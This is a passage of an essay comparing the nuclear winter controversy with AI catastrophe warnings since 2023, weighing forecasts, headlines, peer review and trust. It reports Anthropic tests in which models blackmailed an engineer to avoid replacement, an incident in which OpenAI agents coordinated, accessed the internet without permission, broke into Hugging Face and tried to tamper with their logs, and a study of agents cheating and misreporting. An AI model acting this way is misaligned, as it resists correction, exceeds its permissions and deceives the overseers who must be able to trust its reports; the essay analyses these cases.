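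In the 1980s, the people whose distrust mattered most were other scientists and government officials. Writing in *Nature* for fellow scientists, Emanuel accused the field of lacking integrity. *Advocacy* (2025), based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, separates the fear of losing the public's trust from the fear of losing colleagues' trust. It argues that only other scientists can judge whether someone's methods are objective, so a good reputation with the public does not protect against a bad one in the field. None of the experiments described here asked scientists to rate a colleague who campaigns. Pentagon officials would be even harder to study this way, because many already had reasons to reject deep cuts to nuclear arsenals.

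The experiments also separate advocacy from exaggeration, which the dispute over nuclear winter did not. Dr Wilson's readers could not tell whether he had left out a caveat or claimed a consensus that did not exist. Much of the case against Sagan was that he had done these things, and other scientists took months or years to make it. A closer test would show people an alarming forecast, tell them months later that other scientists had found a milder result, and then give them a new warning from the same field. Some participants would see the original forecast with its doubts included, to test whether candour at the start protects trust later.

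## How AI catastrophe scenarios have been published since 2023

None of the experiments on trust followed an alarming forecast through to its correction, but several warnings about AI have been issued and corrected in public since 2023. They range from a single sentence without evidence to a forecast with specific dates, which its authors revise every few months. They also differ in who checked them before publication and what their authors later changed.

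### The extinction statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed, according to IT Brew (2023), including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI companies. Of the three scientists who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for the methods behind modern AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed and Yann LeCun of Meta did not.

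The statement gave no probability, date or mechanism, so reviewers had no specific claim to check beforehand and no one could correct it later. It showed only what the signatories were willing to put their names to, which was the organisers' aim. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported a preamble in which the organisers wrote that people find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks and that they wanted to "open up discussion".

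The one-sentence statement had to leave out whatever its hundreds of signatories disagreed about, so a reader could not tell whether a signatory put the chance of extinction at one in ten or one in ten thousand. The same day, the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked whether the warning was a marketing ploy, since many signatories were selling the technology. That suspicion is reasonable for the executives, but it does not explain why Bengio, a university professor, signed.

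### AI 2027 and its moving dates

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published *AI 2027*, a story about the next few years in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly become far more capable than people. In the bad ending, the systems pursue goals their makers did not intend and, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, move against humans as early as 2030. If the companies keep control, a few dozen technology owners and American officials end up with most of the power. Lifland said in an August 2026 interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that the group had found no good scenario that followed events all the way through.

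AI 2027 appeared on a website and was not refereed by a journal, though its authors said that more than 100 people had given feedback. They also acknowledged in the launch post that, while they were writing, Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion, the point at which AI research speeds up dramatically, had moved from 2027 to 2028. They kept 2027 in the story because it was still his single most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. His median was later than his most likely year because his forecast had a long tail of later dates. Readers who saw only the title would have taken 2027 as the authors' central estimate.

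The most detailed criticism came two months later in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the pseudonymous writer titotal (2025), who attacked the calculation behind the dates, partly because it had no error bars on inputs that strongly affected the answer. Lifland checked titotal's draft for factual errors, although he disagreed with much of it. He and Kokotajlo acknowledged a few mistakes, promised to fix most of them and paid titotal $500. They did not accept that the errors overturned their main conclusion, that AI might well outperform human programmers by 2027. The blogger thezvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, welcomed the substance of the critique but thought it demanded too close a fit to past data in places.

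The forecast dates depend heavily on the assumptions behind them. The forecasters relied on a measure from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. METR estimates a system's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Suppose a system can handle one-hour tasks and full automation of programming requires tasks that take a person three working years, or about 6,000 hours. The horizon must then double 12.6 times, which takes 69 months if each doubling takes 5.5 months. If tasks of one working year are enough and the horizon doubles every four months, the wait is 44 months. If each doubling also takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the wait is 27 months.

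Kokotajlo changed the first two of these inputs in this way between December 2025 and April 2026. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), he cut the required horizon because Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, a judgement rather than a measurement. The third input, whether the doublings themselves speed up, is still disputed. By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) were listing that dispute among the "huge weaknesses" of their method and had begun to try alternatives.

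| Date of forecast | What the authors expected |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion: most likely year 2027, median 2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| December 2025 | Full automation of programming 3 to 5 years later than in their first model |
| April 2026 | Automated programmer: median mid-2028, down from late 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier dates; an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
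| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely during 2027 (all authors of the update) |

The rows describe different milestones, so they do not form a single series, but the authors' expectations moved later and then earlier again within nineteen months. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributed the December delay largely to lower estimates of how much AI would speed up research before taking it over completely. Newspapers made that delay look larger than it was. In a later clarification, summarised by Longterm Wiki, the authors complained that the Guardian, the Washington Post and the Independent had compared the old most likely year with the new median.

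The authors have often corrected themselves publicly and explained why, which few forecasters do. But a forecast that moves by years when a few inputs change is weak evidence for any particular year, including the most recent estimate.

### A laboratory's blackmail test

Anthropic publicised a different kind of warning, based on experiments with AI models. It had already reported that its model Claude Opus 4, placed in a fictional office, often tried to blackmail an engineer by threatening to reveal the engineer's affair if the company replaced the model. In June 2025, *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright et al., 2025) reported similar tests on 16 models from several developers. The researchers gave the models harmless business goals and access to company information, then threatened to replace them or gave the company plans that conflicted with those goals.

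Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic's summary that "in at least some cases", models from every developer resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets when that was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. The researchers had removed the harmless options, so the test could show that a model was capable of blackmail but not how often one would try it in ordinary use. The 96% in the headline of Nolan (2025), *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, was the highest rate under those conditions.

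The study came out as a preprint, before peer review and most outside checking. Anthropic released its method so that others could repeat the tests, according to FOX 29's *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds*. The marketing explanation fits this case poorly, because the company was publicising bad behaviour by its own product, though it did have some commercial reason to show that its competitors' models behaved no better.

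### The ransomware paper

The clearest failure concerned a harm that was supposedly already happening. In April 2025, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) claimed that AI was behind most ransomware attacks, in which software locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Two of its four authors worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's business school, MIT Sloan, and two at a security company, Safe Security. The paper examined more than 2,800 incidents and attributed 80.83 percent of those in 2024 to attackers who used AI.

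The document was a working paper, which universities publish without journal refereeing. It had little effect until an MIT Sloan blog post publicised the figure. Trade reporters treated the figure as reliable. Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that it rested on "comprehensive, real-world data" and that AI had "powered" the attacks. The paper's sentence was about attackers who used AI, which includes a criminal who drafts an email with a chatbot, even if AI had no part in the break-in.

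Security specialists objected in late October. Kevin Beaumont, who monitors ransomware groups, said that the paper claimed without evidence that almost every major group used AI, and that it included Emotet, a criminal operation that had not existed for years. Gooding (2025) found that none of the American government advisories cited in the paper mentioned AI. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* reproduces a passage in which Beaumont wrote that investigators called in after attacks find that intruders got in through stolen passwords and unpatched equipment, as they always have.

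MIT Sloan removed the paper and announced a revised version, according to Techzine. Prior review would have helped most in this case, because any specialist who read the paper before the blog post could have raised the same objections. The correction came quickly once experts examined it, but the figure had already circulated for months.

### The slower form

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues), which the British government published in February 2026, came out of a much longer process. Its more than 90 named authors and contributors include Hinton and two prominent sceptics, the Princeton University computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. Governments and international organisations nominated some of the group to an advisory panel that commented on the text.

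The report gave no single forecast, finding it plausible that by 2030 progress would slow, continue at its current rate, or accelerate sharply if AI began to speed up AI research. A range that wide gives a government little help in choosing a date to prepare for, but it honestly reflects what such a varied group could agree on. This agreement is also more useful than the 2023 sentence, because readers can see the evidence and the outcomes the group considers possible.

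The disadvantage of this form is that a report takes many months to write, so it could not include events later in 2026 that bore directly on the accelerating path.

### The September 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), published on 28 September, was the most prominent warning of 2026. It argued that AI could compress years of progress in AI research and development into months or less. Its 22 authors included Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. The company scientists signed in a personal capacity, according to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο* (2026).

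The argument starts with the companies' own figures. At Anthropic, the share of approved code written by AI rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent to 26 percent between March and August 2026. If AI could do all of this work at today's running costs, one company's computers could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that the leading companies now employ. Those systems would then design better and cheaper successors, which would enlarge the workforce again.

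Whether this loop speeds up or fades depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Chan and colleagues express this with a number, *r*, the returns to research effort. In the simplest version of the model, the automated workforce grows in proportion to the *r*-th power of all the research done so far. The time needed to double that total then changes by a factor of 2^(1−*r*) at each step:

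- With *r* = 0.8, each doubling takes 15 percent longer than the last, and progress fades.
- With *r* = 1, every doubling takes the same time.
- With *r* = 1.2, each doubling takes 13 percent less time than the last, and progress accelerates.

The paper relies on an earlier study with central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half of full automation. This projection depends heavily on the second condition.

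Chan and colleagues call the evidence on the obstacles to an intelligence explosion mixed. Researchers need computers to test ideas. The limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not cause an explosion if these experiments must grow along with the largest models, but nobody knows whether they must. The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress past 2028. Training a large model can take three months or more, no matter how many automated researchers there are. Chan and colleagues conclude that productivity gains have "not yet reached" the level an explosion would need but are probably approaching it. They ask governments to require reports on how far companies have automated research, to develop ways of slowing it, and to prepare for the effects.

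*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) came out in a working paper series run by the Centre for the Governance of AI and a Cambridge programme on AI safety and policy. The authors thank four people for comments, as well as staff at the Centre. All four had co-written work that the paper cites as evidence, including the estimate of *r*. They were well placed to catch misuse of their own results, but less likely than outsiders to doubt the approach. The field is small in other ways too. Six of the 22 authors had also worked on the International AI Safety Report, and one of them, Sören Mindermann, had co-written the blackmail study.

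### What the headlines kept

Reporters covered the September paper within hours. Olson (2026) and Stan (2026) both took their headlines, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* and *The window for action may close*, from its last sentence. The table shows this headline and three others beside the wording they came from.

| Warning | Original wording | Headline |
|---|---|---|
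| Extinction statement, 2023 | A priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war | "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War" (Center for AI Safety) |
| Blackmail tests, 2025 | "In at least some cases", in invented scenarios | "AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown" (FOX 29) |
| Ransomware paper, 2025 | 80.83 percent "attributed to threat actors utilizing AI" | "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence" (MIT Sloan) |
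| Intelligence explosion paper, 2026 | "Once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close" | "The window for action may close" (Stan) |

The Center for AI Safety wrote the first of these four headlines for its own announcement, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), and MIT Sloan wrote the third. The center's headline turned a sentence about priorities into a claim about the size of the risk, which the signatories had not made. Press offices, as well as reporters, can be responsible for lost caveats.

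The articles were usually more careful than their headlines. FOX 29 told readers that the blackmail scenarios were fictional. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Systems Can Misbehave if Cornered, Anthropic Says* kept the word "simulated" and included Anthropic's advice to be careful about giving models sensitive information without supervision. InfoCom listed obstacles that might prevent an intelligence explosion.

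Other articles left out the uncertainty in their sources. Chan and colleagues had written that "some tentative extrapolations" suggest that AI will be able to carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. The South Korean report *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대* (정, 2026) kept roughly the same date but presented the extrapolation as the researchers' own view that most such projects could be automated within two years.

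### What happened outside the scenarios

A long-standing warning about AI came true in July 2026. OpenAI had assigned roughly 1,200 AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, to work separately on tests of hacking skill. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, accessed the internet without permission, broke into the AI model host Hugging Face, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

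The incident is much stronger evidence than the blackmail study was that AI agents can escape the limits set for them, because nobody had designed the escape. It does not confirm everything in the scenarios, since OpenAI had given these agents hacking tasks, and breaking into a company for private information falls far short of taking lasting control of anything. But sceptics can no longer say that such behaviour occurs only in tests built to produce it.

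METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, with access to internal data and about fifteen interviews. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment for the work, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

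METR's central figure, based on an index of benchmark scores, was 1.9 times, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable choices in the analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR's staff said this gap might exist because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said AI made them up to 12 times as fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported both that number and METR's view that it was very weak evidence.

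Outsiders cannot check the estimate properly because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. That is a serious reason, but readers still have to trust METR's result. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it stood to gain financially from evidence of rapid progress.

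In a filing for the same share sale, Anthropic told investors more cautiously that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, read METR's report and thought Anthropic had already passed the threshold, as described in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Companies have some reason to word such filings carefully, since investors can sue over misleading statements.

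### New forecasts and the sceptics' reply

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised the dates in their AI 2027 forecast again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is roughly what a doubling comes to if AI accounts for 80 percent of it (2 to the power 0.8). They judged this to be five months ahead of the pace in AI 2027. They now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down, meaning a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They called for a pause in developing the most advanced models.

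Their model had not predicted this. In August, even its most aggressive version had given less than a 4 percent chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. The authors concluded that the model was wrong and reset it to fit METR's estimate. The estimate could instead be too high. Repeating the calculation with METR's full range of 1.3 to 3 puts the part due to AI between about 1.2 and 2.4, and the low end would leave the August forecast largely intact. The authors wrote that they were publishing quickly because of the urgency and that the modelling might contain errors, but they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusion.

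Others drew more limited conclusions. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026), who had co-written the September paper, treated the finding as strong evidence that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at slightly under half, and worried that some people were treating superintelligence that year as the expected outcome.

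The sceptics' best evidence comes from Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which used data that OpenAI and Google had released on how their own staff use AI. It found that the systems handled much shorter tasks in real research than METR's tests suggest. From June to October, the length of real task that OpenAI's systems could complete with 80 percent reliability grew far more slowly than either AI 2027 or METR's trend would predict. Naam attributed the gap to benchmarks, which need tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong and so leave out the messier parts of research.

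Naam's finding and METR's are compatible. METR's estimate was for well-specified tasks, and its staff warned that an index of easily checked tasks might exaggerate the real improvement. Naam used little or no Anthropic data, because Anthropic had not released any in comparable detail. Naam and METR therefore mostly examined different companies, and each had data the other could not see.

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" argued that AI would change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adapt slowly. Faster research at Anthropic does not refute that, since their objection is about what happens outside the laboratories. Chan and colleagues concede part of the argument, writing that even superhuman systems might not greatly accelerate technology because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. They also cite a 2026 study of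 unreliable AI agents, co-written by Kapoor and Narayanan, on how such systems disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misreport their work. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long criticised language models for similar unreliability. The Hugging Face attack does not refute his criticism, since an agent that ignores its instructions is both unreliable and dangerous.

The older argument that AI could not do such work has held up less well. The best systems now complete research tasks that take experts hours or days, whereas in 2023 they could only complete tasks that take seconds, although GPT-6 still fails some debugging problems that experienced OpenAI researchers can solve. In late November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities were also becoming harder to measure. That makes the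 remaining disagreement harder to settle with tests, but at the end of 2027 anyone can check the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher that year.

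## Where the comparison between nuclear winter and AI warnings holds

The disputes over nuclear winter and AI warnings differ in several ways. For example, the public will know at the end of 2027 whether one AI forecast was right, but nuclear winter predictions have no such date. Few writers have compared the two disputes. People who study AI policy often draw on nuclear history, but for other purposes. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of that work, discusses a proposal to adapt mutual assured destruction to AI and a study of security breaches in the Manhattan Project.

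Ben Landau-Taylor made the most direct comparison in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026). He argues that popular fears of technological doom have followed the same pattern since the First World War. Intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilisation if taken to its extreme, and their reasoning is usually sound within its assumptions. Some of them then vividly describe it happening within a decade or two, with looser arguments but honest caveats. Activists, reporters and novelists drop the caveats. After twenty or thirty years people lose interest, though nobody has settled the argument. Landau-Taylor applies this pattern to nuclear winter, overpopulation, global warming and AI, and concludes that readers should judge each forecast on its technical merits.

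He is right that the caveats disappeared in much the same way in 1983 and in the AI headlines. But his account of the climate science is too harsh. He writes that the nuclear winter models "have not held up well to empirical verification" and cites the Kuwait fires and the Canadian wildfire smoke of 2017. The Kuwaiti fires were too spread out, and the Canadian plume held too little soot, to test the models fully. A list of predicted dooms that never happened is also weak evidence about extinction, because nobody would be left to record an extinction that did happen.

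The American Conservative's *Will AI Kill Us All?* is sceptical for a similar reason, citing a lifetime of extinction predictions. It recalls nuclear winter as "an extinction-level event endorsed by scientists as renowned as Carl Sagan", although Turco disowned the extinction claim and Thompson and Schneider withdrew it. The article doesn't dismiss the AI warnings, but it wants the scientists to be much more specific. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) lists nuclear winter among the disasters AI might cause, but wrongly attributes it to radioactive fallout instead of smoke.

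In *Today's AI Threat* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024), Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack wrote that AI resembles the "uncertain and complex cascades" of a nuclear winter more than the sudden destruction of a nuclear war. Their comparison describes how the harm would spread through society and has no bearing on whether the warnings are credible. Vox's *What could actually kill us all?* (2023) observed that experts disagree heatedly about nuclear winter but far more about AI. That difference matters for credibility because climate modellers broadly agreed by 1990 on how much a given amount of smoke would cool the land, while AI researchers have no comparable area of agreement.

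None of these writers compares nuclear winter and AI warnings point by point, so the analysis below is new, except for arguments credited to someone by name.

### What the two have in common

Nobody can fully test either claim. Testing nuclear winter would require a nuclear war, and if AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to record it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that "scientific claims require falsifiability" to keep them from becoming religious arguments.

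A warning also cannot be tested if people act on it. If governments had cut their arsenals below Sagan's threshold, the absence of a nuclear winter would not have shown whether he was right. The latest forecast from the AI 2027 team assumes that companies do not deliberately slow down, so if they do, its failure to come true will prove little.

Both results depend on a few inputs. An error in the soot inputs changes the size of the predicted cooling. In the model of an intelligence explosion, a small error in *r*, the returns to research effort, can also change whether progress accelerates or fades. Sagan proposed a threshold for nuclear winter, but it did not appear in later climate models. The AI model has a threshold at *r* = 1, although nobody knows whether real research behaves like the model. The lowest of the central estimates of *r* that Chan and colleagues used is not far above 1.

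The argument that AI would kill everyone also has weak points. Kraus (2025) reviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for Lawfare and judged that its argument rests on three unsettled questions.

In both cases, the people giving the warnings also want a policy. Sagan wanted deep cuts in arsenals, and the AI 2027 team wants a pause in developing the most advanced models. Landau-Taylor notes that calls for some form of world government have accompanied each of these fears. His examples include a 1932 British parliamentary debate in which Clement Attlee, later prime minister, feared that bombing would wipe out civilisation and proposed putting civil aviation under international control.

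A forecast needs stronger evidence when it is used to support a larger request. Chan and colleagues want companies to report on automation, and those reports would be useful even if no intelligence explosion followed, because they would show that it was not happening. Cutting nuclear arsenals by nine-tenths is much harder to justify on climatic grounds if the forecast is badly wrong.

### Where they differ

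Engineers can run today's AI systems and watch what they do, but nobody in 1983 could burn a modern city to measure the soot. The Hugging Face break-in and METR's assessment of Anthropic both provided such evidence. The nearest equivalent for nuclear winter, the Kuwait fires, came more than seven years after the TTAPS paper and tested only some of its inputs.

The two cases differ in which steps have the most evidence. Scientists understand the later steps of nuclear winter, from smoke to cold to failed harvests, better than the fires that start them. For the AI scenarios, researchers are collecting evidence about the early steps, such as the automation of programming, but have almost none about how a system would kill people everywhere.

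Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told Scripps News that a much smarter AI system might trick a person into making and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, compared making such a virus to building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece brings down the whole model. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic because he thought the industry was acting irresponsibly, acknowledged that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to the Los Angeles Times.

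Many AI warnings come from companies that build the systems and profit from them. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, told the Los Angeles Times that extinction arguments are tempting for the leading laboratories because they help "recruit certain types of folks". The critics of TTAPS complained about politics rather than profit. A frightening product may impress investors but attract regulators, so a company's financial interest is not enough to tell which way its warnings are biased. The suspicion of a profit motive also hardly applies to someone who resigns.

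Some Cold War scientists had conflicts of interest too. *Strange Stability* (Matias, 2026) discusses a book of the same name by the Harvard historian Benjamin Wilson. Wilson found that the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, whom later activists took as models of the independent nuclear scientist, were working for weapons makers while they criticised a weapon in *Scientific American*. Matias worries that wealthy AI experts who tell apocalyptic stories may be building the same kind of career. He proposes paying people in universities, government, charities and auditing firms to evaluate AI independently, and admits that this is also an argument about who gets the money.

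Publishing before peer review was unusual enough in 1983 to draw criticism in itself. AI research normally appears in preprints and on company websites, so the same criticism would apply to most of the field, including careful work. Access is also faster now. Scientists without a draft waited 54 days to see the TTAPS inputs, while titotal could examine the AI 2027 calculation as soon as it was online. It is more useful to ask whether outsiders can check an AI warning. They can't if a company has removed the most informative evidence from an assessment, however long the review lasted.

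The AI forecasts are also for nearer dates. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years at more than 10 percent, and Soares calls extinction the most likely outcome. Most of the people making these forecasts will still be working in the field when the dates pass. *Notes from the other existential risk*, by a climate campaigner, points out that people working on AI safety may have less time to learn from their mistakes than the climate movement had.

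### The argument for early publicity

Sagan and his colleagues could have waited for *Science* to publish their paper before going public. The argument for going public first is that the stakes are too high for delay, journals are slow, and the people at risk have a right to know.

High stakes make delay more harmful if something can happen in the meantime. They also mean a false alarm can do more damage, which is the reason for Sagan's rule about evidence. The length of the delay matters too. In *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*, Sagdeev and Cochran, who took part in talks between scientists of the two countries, write that large changes in global policy generally come only after long struggles by coalitions. Eight weeks is a small part of a struggle that lasts years, but it is more significant in AI. If the length of the tasks that AI can handle doubles every four months,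 it grows by about a third in 54 days, though no law or treaty takes shape that fast.

Journals can fairly be criticized for slow review, but experts can review work outside a journal. The April 1983 meeting on the TTAPS results took five days, and security specialists quickly found the faults in the MIT ransomware paper. Both campaigns' organizers had months to ask for such a review. This answer fails only when evidence arrives so fast that even a week's delay would do harm, and a group in that position can still publish its inputs along with its warning.

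The right to know is the strongest of the three premises. People who would starve in a nuclear winter had a right to hear about it, but Livermore's severe estimate stayed inside the laboratory for decades. Caution can also make experts less frank than their listeners. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* describes a dinner at which guests, urged to speak their minds, told an elected official that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. In reply, the official expressed worry about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

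If the public has a right to know about a danger, it also has a right to know how sure the experts are. *Parade* readers learned of the danger but not of the range of results, so the early publicity met only part of that right. The right to know also supports telling people early, but it doesn't support any particular way of telling them, such as hiring a public relations agency or staging a conference.

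Private warnings are a possible alternative, but they suit nuclear weapons better than AI. In 1983 two governments held nearly all the warheads. AI development involves tens of firms and countries, as Klyman and Piliero pointed out in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2024, and it is much harder to brief that many quietly.

### The argument for waiting

Critics of early publicity say that a failed forecast discredits later ones. A small calculation shows how large the damage could be. Suppose a listener is 70 percent sure that a source is reliable. She thinks that reliable sources get 20 percent of their forecasts wrong and that other sources get 60 percent wrong. The source then gets one wrong. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, her new confidence is:

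*0.7 × 0.2 / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.14 / 0.32 ≈ 44 percent*

One miss has lowered her trust in the source by 26 percentage points. A correct forecast would have raised it by only 12, and after a miss the source needs two correct forecasts in a row to restore it. The figures are invented, but when people already trust a source, a miss generally lowers their trust more than a success raises it, because they expect the source to be right and learn little from a success.

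The calculation treats a forecast as either right or wrong, but many warnings are statements of probability. Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, made a similar point in reply to an earlier critic in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He had put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 33 percent, so he thought it probably would not happen. Suppose a source warns of a 10 percent chance of disaster. No disaster follows 90 percent of the time if the source is reliable, and 99 percent of the time if the source is alarmist and the real chance is 1 percent.

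| What the listener sees | Chance if the source is reliable | Chance if it is not | Her confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One forecast fails | 20% | 60% | 44% |
| One forecast succeeds | 80% | 40% | 82% |
| One fails, then two succeed | 13% | 10% | 76% |
| A "10 percent" disaster does not happen | 90% | 99% | 68% |
| Ten separate "10 percent" disasters do not happen | 35% | 90% | 47% |

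A source that states a probability therefore avoids nearly all the damage to its credibility when one predicted event doesn't happen. Landau-Taylor complains that cautious forecasters are never publicly proven wrong. The last row addresses part of that complaint, since ten such warnings without the event would do about as much harm as one failed prediction made with certainty. But the row assumes that all ten warnings come from the same source. Different people warned about overpopulation, nuclear winter and AI, though Ehrlich was involved in the first two. A listener who blames AI researchers for the failed famine forecasts of the 1970s is treating all scientists who issue warnings as a single source.

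The protection a stated probability gives also depends on what the listener heard. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that inside a laboratory a 10 percent chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while almost nobody would accept that risk from a plane or a drug. Someone who hears "AI will kill us by 2035" will consider the prediction wrong if it doesn't happen, whatever probability the researcher gave.

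Opponents may also gain an excuse to ignore the subject. Officials could dismiss nuclear winter as Sagan's politics, and errors in a warning make such dismissal easier. A commenter on *AI scares and changing public beliefs* imagined the United Nations climate panel retracting a chapter of a report because of faulty methods. The commenter thought well-informed people might trust the panel more while its opponents would cite the retraction for years, but still favoured honesty.

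Determined opponents rarely need the excuse, which weakens this premise. Weinberger's conclusion did not depend on how severe the climatic effects were, so a more careful campaign would probably not have changed the Pentagon's position. Past exaggeration instead does harm by giving undecided people, such as the writer in The American Conservative, a reason to wait.

A commenter in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that public advocacy can backfire but rightly says that avoiding publicity is open to an equal objection, since researchers who do so may achieve too little, too slowly. Listing bad outcomes therefore can't settle the question for either side. The case for waiting is strongest when researchers would otherwise make unqualified predictions with near dates, and weakest when they would publish a range together with the inputs behind it.

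### What scientists who warn can do

*Parade* could have given the central estimate beside the worst case in a few more words. *AI 2027* gave its central estimate in a footnote, and a note was added to the foreword after readers took the title as a prediction. The note gave its authors' medians, which ranged from 2028 to 2032. Readers are more likely to notice a title than a footnote, so the central estimate should appear wherever the alarming one does. This works less well when no central estimate is defensible. The National Academies committee gave none for nuclear winter, and an individual's estimate of a 10 percent chance of extinction comes from judgement. In such cases the honest course is to say what the number is based on.

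Outside review before the press release is the practice most likely to prevent an outright error, as the ransomware paper shows. It is less likely to catch an assumption that reviewers and authors share, because reviewers in a small field have often worked with the people they review. At least one reviewer should be someone who expects to disagree, and the objections should be published with the paper. If Sagan had released the transcript of the April 1983 meeting, nobody would have needed to argue about what the Soviet scientist said.

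Policy is hard to keep apart from findings. Asterisk's *Merchants of Certainty* describes how the public came to see climate science as the justification for an international regulatory system, which made the research hard to separate from the regulations. Sagan's exchange with Nader showed how quickly an audience asks about policy. Putting findings and policy conclusions in separate documents by different authors partly solves the problem, as when SCOPE published its report and readers drew their own conclusions. The experiments on trust suggest that recommending a policy does only modest damage by itself, so a scientist gains more by choosing a policy that depends on the well-established part of the findings than by recommending none.

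Public correction can limit the damage from a miss. Suppose the listener in the calculation also believes that reliable sources admit 60 percent of their misses and other sources 30 percent. Her confidence in a source then falls from 70 percent to 61 if the source admits a miss, and to 31 if it does not. The correction works only if it reaches the people who heard the original claim. Thompson and Schneider published theirs in *Foreign Affairs*, where it could not reach most of the people who had read *Parade*.

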